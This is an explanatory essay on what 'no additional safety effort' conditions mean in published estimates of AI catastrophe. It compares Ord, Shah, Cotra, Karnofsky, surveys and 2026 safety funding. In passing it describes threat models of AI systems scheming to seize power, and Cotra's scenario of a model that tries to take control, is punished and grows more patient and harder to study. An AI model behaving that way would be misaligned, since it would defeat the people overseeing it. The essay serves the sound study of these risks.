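# What "no additional safety effort" estimates of AI catastrophe hold fixed

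## What the phrase "no additional safety effort" does in an estimate

People who study AI risk often estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some add a condition, such as "by default", "on business as usual", or "without additional safety work". The condition specifies what humanity does about the danger, and it can change the estimate considerably. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is may give different probabilities because one assumes a vigorous response and the other deliberately leaves it out. For the same reason, two people who give the same probability may disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

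### Which catastrophe, and whose number

Estimates differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Some writers mean a takeover by misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes such a takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Others mean human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a collapse of civilisation without recovery or a permanent dystopia, as well as extinction.

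The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe matters for AI in particular. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he was not claiming that AI is an extinction risk. An AI system that had taken control might well keep people alive because it found them interesting, but he would still call that an existential catastrophe, because humanity would no longer decide its own future. Since extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, anyone who estimates the probability of both from AI must make the figure for existential catastrophe at least as high.

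It can also be unclear what kinds of AI catastrophe an estimate covers. Ord gives a one in ten chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five things that this heading might cover, including systems that scheme to seize power, systems that faithfully obey a malicious owner, and systems that upset nuclear strategy as a by-product of their ordinary function. It finds Ord's book unclear about which of the five the estimate includes.

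All these figures are personal judgments. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases, the way insurers do for house fires. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across strikes the Earth in an average century at about one in 1.5 million, but Ord points out that whether humanity would survive the impact is largely guesswork. He put his own probabilities in a separate table from the scientific ones and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He still published them, because readers can't tell from the word "serious" whether a risk is one in a million or one in ten.

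*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, objects that even this is too confident, because nobody has shown that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and forecasters of unprecedented events get little or no feedback to learn from. This is a strong objection to treating the figures as measurements, but a weaker one to using them to state a view clearly, which is roughly the use Ord claims for them. The four critics could not agree whether unreliable numbers are worse than none.

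### Probabilities with and without a condition

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI includes one. He puts the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%. If that happens, he thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 20% applies only if such a system is created, so reporting it without that condition would double Ord's estimate.

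The condition that concerns safety effort works in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that effort either stays flat or rises. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | flat) × P(flat) + P(catastrophe | rises) × P(rises),

where the upright bar means "supposing that". Take an invented forecaster who thinks the risk is 30% if effort stays flat and 10% if it rises, and who expects it to rise with a probability of 75%. Her overall figure is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75, or 15%. She can truthfully report 30%, 10% or 15%, depending on the question.

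The *baseline* is the safety effort that an estimator assumes when giving a probability. A *no-additional-effort estimate*, such as the forecaster's 30%, is a probability of catastrophe given that safety effort does not rise above some baseline, whether or not the estimator has stated that baseline. An *all-things-considered estimate*, such as her 15%, accounts for the safety effort that the estimator expects. Her 10% is neither kind, because it assumes that the extra effort has been made.

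### Two bullets and one

In his book, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting every source of risk he could think of as well as sources nobody has foreseen. He describes this as an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for the substantial efforts people will probably make as the dangers grow. He says other authors often assume business as usual, meaning that concern and resources "stay where they are today". Had he done the same, his estimates would have been "substantially higher", and he thinks they would have misled readers by overstating the chance that a catastrophe occurs.

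The book illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. Humanity was perhaps heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but will probably remove one before pulling the trigger, and might just have time to remove the other. With six chambers, two bullets mean a risk of one in three and one bullet means one in six. Ord confirmed this arithmetic to Wiblin and colleagues, giving "about one in three this century" as his best guess if people carry on mostly ignoring the risks. In his view, then, the response he expects will lower the risk by about seventeen percentage points, and a stronger response could lower it by up to seventeen more.

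Ord's two figures differ by a factor of two, which is less than the factor of three by which he concedes that any single entry in his table may be wrong. The difference can still be informative. If he has misjudged how hard it is to control a very capable AI system, the mistake will push both figures in the same direction, so the ratio between them may be roughly right even if both figures are wrong.

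If Ord's one in three is a conditional probability, his two figures also imply that he thinks humanity will more likely than not do better than business as usual, though he does not say so. Call the chance of business as usual *q*. The worlds in which business continues as usual then contribute *q*/3 to the total risk. Since the total is one sixth, *q* cannot exceed one half, and it can equal one half only if the risk in every other world is zero. If *q* were a quarter, the risk in the worlds where people do respond would be one in nine. The one in six therefore depends on a political forecast as much as on any view about technology.

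Ord based the forecast on how he expected people to respond as dangerous technologies mature. He told Wiblin and colleagues that signs of the technologies' power will become impossible to ignore, near misses will alarm people, and good arguments will persuade them even earlier. The evidence since then is mixed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord described Covid as a warning shot that produced a weaker reaction than he and many biosecurity specialists had expected. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The reaction to AI was stronger than he had expected. Within sixteen months, the risk of extinction from AI had gone from a speculative academic worry to a subject of international summits, though the largest technology companies had also begun to race one another. He declined to issue new figures and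 said that none had "moved that far".

In the same talk, Ord distinguished two reasons a risk estimate can fall. People can reduce the danger, as they have by emitting less carbon than they would have under business as usual. Or new evidence can show that the danger was always smaller than the worst fears, as when scientists narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. An all-things-considered estimate can fall for either reason, so someone who sees only the new number cannot tell whether safety work succeeded or the problem was easier all along.

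Ord's book and interview give different definitions of business as usual. The book describes resources that stay at today's level. In the interview, co-host Arden Koehler proposed that it meant extrapolating today's activity into the future without much more effort, as opposed to doing nothing at all, and Ord accepted that. The two definitions differ when the trend is upward. Ord immediately acknowledged that the phrase is hard to define, and that a guess that assumes certain trends either stay level or continue is less clear than an ordinary probability. This is one reason he prefers the all-things-considered figure, although he grants that it is puzzling in its own way, since making such an estimate requires predicting whether people will take the author's advice.

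The two bullets cover all the risks together. Ord gives no separate business-as-usual figure for AI, and one can't be derived from his published numbers. If the risks are independent, his figures for everything except AI combine to about 9%. If business as usual also makes none of the risks smaller, the risk from AI could be anywhere from 10%, if AI accounts for none of the extra risk, to about 27%, if AI accounts for all the extra risk needed to bring the total to one in three. Doubling the one in ten to one in five gives a figure within that range, but nothing Ord wrote supports it over nearby figures. He named AI and engineered pandemics as the two largest risks when he explained what sort of response he had in mind, which makes the bottom of the range unlikely.

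### A family of phrases

Phrases similar to "business as usual" don't all mean the same thing. Cotra's title refers to "specific countermeasures", and she makes three assumptions. AI companies race to build the most powerful systems they can. One training method, which rewards a model based on human feedback on many kinds of task, is enough to build them. The companies also make what she calls a "naive safety effort", in which they put substantial work into making models behave well day to day but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover. Under these assumptions, she thinks takeover is more likely than not. She assumes the racing and the naive effort because they make a clear starting point, and says she doesn't believe they are true. Her estimate therefore assumes substantial safety work and leaves out only the less obvious measures against takeover.

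"By default" is harder to pin down. The Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses it to mean without specific countermeasures, and argues that disaster is then likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems. The newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved* summarises conversations with four researchers who were optimistic that safety would be solved "by default", partly because they expected the existing machine-learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it accumulated. Their default therefore includes some safety effort. Comparing the two claims directly would overstate the disagreement, because they partly describe different scenarios.

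In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) reports the researcher Rohin Shah's estimate of a 90% chance of safety "without additional intervention", which raises the question of whose intervention. The size of the effort can also be vague. Introducing an interview he recorded with Shah in December 2025, Wiblin writes that most people in AI safety expect systems to end up with catastrophically wrong goals "without a massive effort". The phrase leaves open whether the effort already under way counts as massive.

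A stranger who meets any of these expressions might take it to hold one of four things fixed:

- The safety teams inside AI laboratories keep their present staff and duties.
- Governments enforce the laws they have and pass no new ones.
- Money for safety work goes on growing at its recent rate, and only spending above that trend counts as additional.
- Nothing stays fixed at all. "By default" is then a manner of speaking, much like "as things are going", and the number is really an all-things-considered estimate.

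The same change can count as additional effort under one of these readings but not under another. A new law that requires companies to admit outside auditors breaks the condition about regulation but may not change the laboratories' own teams. A laboratory that doubles its safety staff breaks the condition about teams, but if its staff had already been doubling every year, it has only followed the trend. A reader who wrongly assumes that an estimate holds safety work fixed will subtract the benefit of expected work from a figure that already includes it.

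### Who relies on the figures

People choosing careers are among the main readers of such numbers. 80,000 Hours, which published Ord's interview, advises them on which global problems to work on. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* asks whether Ord's table should redirect careers and donations, but warns that the table mainly shows the scale of each problem and shows little about how easily more work would solve it. A graduate who mistakes an all-things-considered 10% for the risk that remains if nobody new joins the field may decide that the problem is too small to work on, when the figure is that low partly because the estimator expects people like that graduate to join.

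Funders use these estimates to divide money among causes. Ord proposes a rule for the world's total spending: where the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more so, each should receive resources in proportion to its share of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he offers little justification for the rule. The rule also requires the same baseline for every risk. On Ord's all-things-considered figures, AI at one in ten should receive three times as much as engineered pandemics at one in thirty. If a business-as-usual guess of one in five replaces the AI figure and the pandemic figure stays the same, the ratio becomes six to one without any new evidence about either risk.

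According to Ord, one British prime minister quoted his book in a speech to the United Nations. Another convened a summit on existential risk from AI. A minister deciding whether to legislate wants to know the risk if the government does nothing. Ord's estimate of one in six is not that figure, because he expected people, including governments, to act. If ministers did nothing because they found one in six tolerable, they would remove part of the reason the estimate was that low.

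## Finding what a published estimate holds fixed

An estimator's baseline often lies scattered across an interview question, a footnote and a reply to some critic. A reader can usually recover it, or establish that the estimator never chose one, by asking five questions:

1. What exact question did the estimator answer?
2. Whose effort does the estimate leave out?
3. From what date does it leave that effort out? This is the *cut-off date*, after which effort counts as additional.
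4. What does everyone else do?
5. Which catastrophe does the estimator mean?

It helps to find the original question first, because it often settles what else the estimate holds fixed. The question is easy to lose because people who repeat a figure usually shorten it, and a small change in wording can change which people it leaves out or which catastrophe it covers.

### Rohin Shah's 90%

Shah's estimate is worth examining in full because people have cited it as an example of optimism among AI researchers and he answered questions about it at length.

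*Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) contains the transcript of an interview that Asya Bergal and two others conducted on 6 August 2019 for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Bergal asked for his credence, or degree of belief, that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research", and finished with "or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, then maybe 90%. He added that 90% felt "way too confident" for a prediction about the future, but was still closer to what he felt.

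The question is loosely worded, as is usual in conversation. "Us" could mean the people in the room, everyone who does safety research, or everyone worried about AI risk. "Things go well" sounds like a claim about the whole future. Three written summaries followed, and each contains a different, more precise version of the question. One is at the top of the transcript, one is in Bergal's post about the interview, and Shah wrote the third for his newsletter.

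| Wording | Whose effort is missing | What has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | "us doing safety research" | Things go well |
| Summary above the transcript | "current longtermists" | AI does not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" |
| Bergal's post | Nobody in particular | AI systems are safe |
| Shah's newsletter | Longtermists | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe |

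Longtermists give great weight to the far future when they decide what to work on. Many people who worried about AI risk in 2019 were longtermists, but not everyone who does safety research is.

In the comments on Bergal's post, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that the same 90% could hardly be right for both the spoken question and the first two summaries. For things to go well, AI must avoid causing extinction or any other disaster. If the chance of avoiding extinction and the chance of things going well are both 90%, there is practically no chance that AI goes badly wrong without killing everyone. Wei Dai thought that claim was far too strong.

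Shah replied that the figure covered only what he called adversarial optimisation against humans, in which an AI system is trying to achieve one thing, people want another, and the two come into conflict. After the interview, he had asked AI Impacts to add a note saying this, which appears early in the transcript. The 90% therefore leaves out other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. In the interview, Shah described people slowly handing the economy over to AI systems until they had no real say in it, without any system having deceived them. He called this effectively an existential catastrophe and said he kept forgetting to take it into account. When Wei Dai asked how likely AI was to cause an existential disaster without human extinction, Shah mostly avoided the question. He said the answer depended entirely on what counts as people's "actual" values, and that he could imagine some definitions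 that would make it above 90% and others that would make it about zero. He said afterwards that he had accidentally answered for disasters that involve no adversarial optimisation.

The summary above the transcript is too narrow in mentioning only extinction. Shah accepted that an AI system in conflict with people could ruin their future without killing them all. He had no separate estimate for that, but said it could be at most 10% to be consistent with his earlier answer. So the remaining 10% seems to cover every existential catastrophe of the adversarial kind.

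He said he had understood the question so narrowly partly because he was speaking to three people, nobody had planned to publish the conversation, and adversarial systems were what he knew about. But he also said that when someone asks him what happens without safety research, he tends to think of the risks that safety research could reduce. The effort Bergal asked him to leave out therefore helped determine which catastrophe he had in mind. Other estimators may well do the same without saying so, so a figure "without safety research" may not cover misuse or a slow loss of control.

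In both his newsletter and his later remarks, Shah leaves out the effort of longtermists. This is an *excluded-group baseline*, a world in which one named group stops contributing and everyone else carries on. Most of his optimism rests on what everyone else does. He expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically, and he expects researchers to fix the underlying fault rather than just patch the symptom. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated some people unfairly. He also thinks that institutions building AI will be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone. In a later online exchange he wrote that many people bring many perspectives to a decision as important as the development of powerful AI, and that longtermists are one of many groups that argue for more care.

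All of this depends on AI improving gradually enough for people to notice faults and correct them. Shah told interviewers that if a system went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70%, or maybe more. He trusted that number even less than his others, because he didn't know what such a world would look like.

Nobody in the interview stated a cut-off date, but "additional" suggests the date of the interview. If so, everything longtermists have done since August 2019 counts as additional effort. If Shah himself counts as a longtermist, this includes his work as head of AGI safety at Google DeepMind, the post he held when Wiblin interviewed him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) A reader in 2026 therefore can't tell from the 10% how much risk would remain if longtermists stopped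 work now. In the later exchange, Shah left out "additional" and wrote of no action from longtermists, which, taken literally, would also remove what they did before 2019.

The 2019 figure is a 10% chance that AI systems whose aims conflict with human aims will cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that longtermists do nothing more after August 2019 and AI researchers keep dealing with problems as they appear. Shah gave no end date for the risk.

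### The figures Shah gave later

In the later exchange, Shah also gave figures for other levels of effort. He put the risk at one in ten if longtermists took no action. He then supposed that their action could halve it, which made his unconditional estimate one in twenty, since he expects longtermists to act. When someone asked about "surprisingly much action" from longtermists, he guessed one in 25 or one in 30, because their extra work probably wouldn't draw extra work from everyone else and returns to research diminish. He could see the risk falling to one in a thousand if their actions were very successful, but that figure depends on how well their work succeeds, not just on how much they do.

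He called the one in twenty "very made up", even more so than the one in ten, and said that every other guess was heavily anchored on the one in ten. He had already told Wei Dai that at another time of day, or with slightly different words, he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. So with the same beliefs, he might have put the risk without longtermists anywhere from 5% to 20%. The halving is also a supposition, so the two figures aren't independent judgments of the risk.

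Shah then revised both figures because he had become pessimistic about worlds with a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI capability jumps suddenly. He thought this should perhaps add about five percentage points to the estimate without longtermists, bringing it to about 15%, and about four to the unconditional estimate, bringing it to about 9%. Someone who still cites Shah for a 90% chance that AI is safe is using a figure he has since revised, and that figure covers a narrower kind of catastrophe than "safe" suggests.

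Shah's comparison of his estimates with Ord's shows why figures should be compared on the same baseline. Ord's overall figure for AI and Shah's figure without action from longtermists are both one in ten, but Ord's already allows for the response he expects. Shah instead compared his own unconditional one in twenty, which he would raise very slightly if he assumed that AGI arrives this century, with Ord's one in five, which is conditional on that arrival. These differ by a factor of about four, which Shah thought wasn't much given how uncertain both figures were. He also reported that Ord, who prefers unconditional estimates, had liked "without action from longtermists" as a way of making a condition precise.

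Another AI Impacts interview produced a pair of numbers that look just like Shah's. According to Shah's summary, the researcher Paul Christiano estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce this loss to 5%. But Christiano was estimating lost expected value, not the probability of catastrophe. A 10% loss of expected value could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half, so his 10% is a probability of catastrophe only if a catastrophe destroys all the value.

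### Assumptions set out in advance

Cotra's assumptions are much easier to find, since she posed the question herself and wrote them down before answering it. Her assumption about the training method concerns technology. The other two, racing and a naive safety effort that includes only basic steps against a takeover, make up her baseline. She defines racing as companies not pausing before their models could defeat all of humanity combined.

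She therefore leaves out the companies' own vigilance about takeover, which Shah's condition includes. Her assumption that the companies race also rules out successful outside pressure to stop. In her scenario, a company that catches its model trying to seize control gives it a large negative reward, which she thinks is likely to make the model more patient and harder to study. Shah expects researchers to learn from such an event. Both describe what happens without special effort, but they disagree about how AI developers behave when something goes wrong, and this explains much of the difference between "more likely than not" and one in ten.

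Cotra's condition describes how companies behave and has no cut-off date, so a reader in 2026 can apply it by asking whether companies still behave that way. She attaches a disclaimer to her two assumptions about behaviour, which she makes to set aside the question of how people would respond to warning signs, because discussions of takeover tend to turn to it. But she is also less hopeful than many safety researchers that laboratories will pause once they reach dangerous territory, and she expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to race ahead. She says the scenario's other simplifications, including a short time before the powerful system arrives and a rapid takeoff, make it considerably scarier than the future she thinks most likely, so her "more likely than not" is not a guide to her overall estimate.

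In 2023 her colleague Holden Karnofsky asked instead whether humanity might avoid an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, where the response to the danger is poor. He put the chance of avoiding it at more than 10%. In that future, the groups and research fields devoted to existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow or gain influence "from here", and their work brings no great surprises. This is close to a *frozen baseline*, a world in which the people, money or rules devoted to safety stay at the level of a given date, in this case the date of his essay.

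That number is only a bound. If the chance of avoiding takeover is above 10%, the chance of takeover is below 90%, and it could be 80% or 20%. Reporting that Karnofsky expects a 90% chance of takeover without more safety work treats his upper limit as his estimate. He needed only a lower bound on the chance of success because he was arguing against people who think that success without a great improvement is practically impossible.

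In Karnofsky's scenario, people outside the specialist safety field still do a lot of safety work. AI companies may invest in more accurate training feedback, use some AI systems to monitor others, and deliberately provoke bad behaviour to train it away. They might do this for commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, without much concern for human survival. Once someone has built safe systems of about human level, those systems can do alignment research, assess threats and monitor other AI. So the 10% estimate holds the number of human specialists fixed, while the total amount of safety work may grow enormously. The estimate covers only AI takeover. Karnofsky says there are further risks, and he thinks extra effort is especially valuable when outcomes are this uncertain.

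Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI gives an all-things-considered estimate of the risk of catastrophe from such AI before 2070, with no condition about safety effort. He breaks the risk into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, from whether people can build sufficiently capable AI agents by 2070 to whether the resulting loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gave him about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Safety effort affects his probabilities for particular steps, such as whether aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Readers can see which steps depend on effort but can't tell how much effort he expected.

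### What surveys ask

With a survey, each respondent may assume a different baseline, and the median then mixes them together.

The largest sample comes from AI Impacts, which in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. The question set no condition about safety effort, so each researcher had to forecast it or ignore it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also describes the outcome more broadly, citing AI Impacts as finding that about 40% of respondents gave a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes", which could include disasters far short of extinction.

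In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says he regretted taking part in the survey. He complains of other gaps, saying it did not specify how AI would cause extinction and was unclear about what the imagined systems could do and when they would arrive. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, answers that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair reason to ask the question, since a researcher can reveal that she is worried without settling on a baseline. It is a weaker reason to treat the median as the risk that remains if nobody does more.

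The survey held before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of people who lead work on existential risk, also set no condition about effort. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI either, although the organisers presented the results as the views of people in AI safety and existential risk. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. These respondents run much of the work that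 a no-additional-effort estimate would leave out, so a leader who gives 25% has presumably allowed for some success by her own organisation.

Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey does mention effort, but in a way that can mislead. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. He wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. His first question asked how likely it is that the future will have drastically less value than it could have had, "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. His second question asked how likely the same outcome is as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

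Bensinger asked about humanity "not doing enough", which left each respondent to forecast how much effort was likely, without assuming it would be low, and then judge whether it would fall short. His notes compare that effort with a world that makes a "huge civilizational effort". For example, ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, might work together for 200 subjective years well before AGI arrives. Because he specified the effort only in this comparison world, two people could both answer 20% although one expects a large safety programme and the other expects hardly any. The figure is closer to the part of the risk from misaligned AI that an enormous research programme could have removed than to the total risk.

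Some respondents noticed how much the answers depended on the comparison. One gave 15% and 30%, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI, who might ignore it. If the researchers had built the system themselves, this respondent would have given about the same answer to both questions. Another, who gave 60% and 80%, wasn't sure whether the second question compared well-behaved AI with the default or with a world that makes a serious effort at alignment. A third observed that a world with so much technical research would probably also spend far more on governance and ethics.

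The clearest baseline belongs to a survey from the previous summer. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI under three conditions:

- At any time, the median was 10% and the mean 23%.
- Within the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.
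- With "no further investment or work" on AI safety and governance by adherents of longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, the median was 25% and the mean 32%.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and "rationality" here refers to a mostly online community that tries to improve its reasoning. The last condition specifies whose effort is missing, and the word "further" means that only effort after the survey is excluded. Clarke and his co-authors also told respondents to assume no other important changes, for example in what people believe about the importance of AI risk, which covers what everyone else does. They defined catastrophe more broadly than Shah, counting any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included cases in which AI was only a significant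 contributing factor and cases in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall far short of their potential. Their 25% and Shah's 10% therefore share nearly the same baseline but cover different outcomes.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* loses this precision when it gives the 25% as the risk "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it". A reader would take that to mean that nobody tries, not even AI companies, governments or academics outside the named communities. The survey's respondents assumed that all of these groups would carry on. If the risk is higher when more people stop work, the estimate for the paraphrased question would be above 25%.

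The median answer to the unconditional question was 10% in Clarke and his colleagues' survey and 30% in Bensinger's later one. This is surprising because the earlier survey's definition of catastrophe included misuse, while Bensinger's covered only catastrophes caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted. The mix of respondents explains some of the gap. Five of the 27 respondents who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, against one of 43 in the earlier survey. Bensinger also pointed to the answer format. He had asked people to supply a number, while the earlier survey offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. He thought this might suggest that low answers were normal. The answer options are therefore part of the exact question. Different assumptions about safety effort may also account for part of the gap, but neither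 survey recorded them.

### Statements of 2025 and 2026

Recent statements are often shorter and leave more for the reader to fill in. Wiblin's sentence about what happens "without a massive effort" has no cut-off date and no probability more precise than "probably". It also describes AI systems ending up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, which is a step short of a catastrophe. Whether such systems cause a disaster depends on what else is in the world. Karnofsky, for example, thinks humanity would have good prospects if misaligned systems were rare compared with aligned ones.

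The sentence's meaning also depends on whether current work counts as part of the "massive effort". In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of the interview that Wiblin was introducing, Shah describes planning that usually has a horizon of three months to five years. If his team's work is part of the massive effort, Wiblin's sentence describes a world without that work. If it is part of the default, the sentence means that things will probably go wrong on roughly the present course, which is much more alarming.

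Other statements give a number without a condition. In a 2026 discussion of the summit survey, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Since he attached no condition about effort, he presumably allowed for whatever safety work he expects, but he didn't describe it. He mostly accepted an estimate by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, in expectation, and would lead to extinction with a probability of about 25%. On those figures, Shlegeris's chance of a takeover that ends in extinction is about 9%. Part of that risk would fall after his ten years, since Greenblatt's figure covers the three centuries following a takeover.

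In the table, "unstated" means that the estimator or each respondent chose the level of safety effort without recording it.

| Estimate | Baseline | Cut-off date | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019: 10% | No more effort from longtermists; other researchers fix problems as they appear | August 2019, by implication | Existential catastrophe from AI whose aims conflict with people's |
| Shah, later: 5%, then about 9% | The effort he expects, longtermists included | None | The same |
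| Carlsmith, 2021: about 5%, later above 10% | Unstated | None | Permanent loss of control to power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Cotra, 2022: more likely than not | Companies race and take only basic precautions against takeover | None | AI takeover |
| Karnofsky, 2023: below 90% | No growth in the specialist field and no surprising insights from it | 2023 | AI takeover |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020: median 10% | Unstated | None | Any existential catastrophe due to AI |
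| Clarke and colleagues, 2020: median 25% | No further work from three named communities | August 2020 | The same |
| Bensinger, 2021: median 20% | Unstated; respondents compare it with a huge research effort | None | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical research |
| Bensinger, 2021: median 30% | Unstated | None | Drastic loss of future value from AI not doing what its deployers wanted |
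| AI Impacts, 2023: median 5% | Unstated | None | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI |
| Summit survey, 2026: median 25% | Unstated | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |
| Shlegeris, 2026: about 35% | Unstated | None | AI takeover within ten years |

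## The possible baselines and what each contains at the end of 2026

Seven of the twelve estimates in the table above have no recorded assumption about how much safety effort to expect. A reader who wants to fill that gap, or an estimator who wants to avoid leaving one, can choose from several baselines. The choice matters because safety effort grew so fast in 2026 that a baseline dated January differs considerably from one dated December.

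### No safety work at all

The *zero baseline* is a world in which companies go on training and selling AI models but nobody does any safety work. To picture this world, an estimator has to decide which activities count as safety work, and much of what AI companies do is hard to classify.

Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers and less likely to do harm. If that counts as safety work, the zero baseline contains products that few people would buy, and so perhaps a much smaller AI industry. If only work aimed at preventing a catastrophe counts, companies keep most of their present practices, including the testing and monitoring that Karnofsky expects them to do for commercial reasons. That makes this baseline similar to Cotra's "naive safety effort".

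The estimator also has to decide when safety work stops. If everyone stops in December 2026, developers can still use the methods, test results and software that safety researchers have produced. If nobody had ever done any safety work, AI itself might be different. Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), one of its inventors was the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Someone else might have invented it, but perhaps later.

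A company that postpones training a model until its security is better is also making a safety effort, even if it employs no extra researchers. In a zero baseline, the training would start on time.

### Frozen headcount

A frozen baseline like Karnofsky's can hold people, money or rules constant. If it holds headcount constant, today's researchers keep working and gaining experience, and employers replace those who leave, but the field adds no posts.

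On a rough count from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations focused on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. In 2022 there were roughly 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas, so the total grew by about 40% a year.

Such a count requires guessing many staff numbers from websites and deciding which organisations to include. The figure of 1,100 includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where perhaps a quarter work on the risks of advanced AI. It leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research outside safety organisations. These omissions probably outweigh the people wrongly included, so 1,100 is probably an underestimate.

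The date of the freeze matters even more. The same 2025 count put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The two figures cover different kinds of work, since security staff also do things like protect models from theft. Even so, this one reassignment involves at least three times as many people as Anthropic's whole technical safety staff in the 2025 count.

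A baseline that freezes headcount on 1 December 2026 includes the dozens of people who have already moved. It includes the 100 who are about to move only if it counts announced moves as well as completed ones. Headcount can also fall. In October, 80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI had fired three employees who were working on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. If the freeze takes effect after their dismissal, the baseline leaves those three posts empty.

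### Frozen money

Funding for AI safety has grown faster than headcount. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so a baseline frozen at its 2025 budget would allow it about as much in a year as it committed that month.

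Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly, keeps a list of what each funder gives. The table shows the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
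| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

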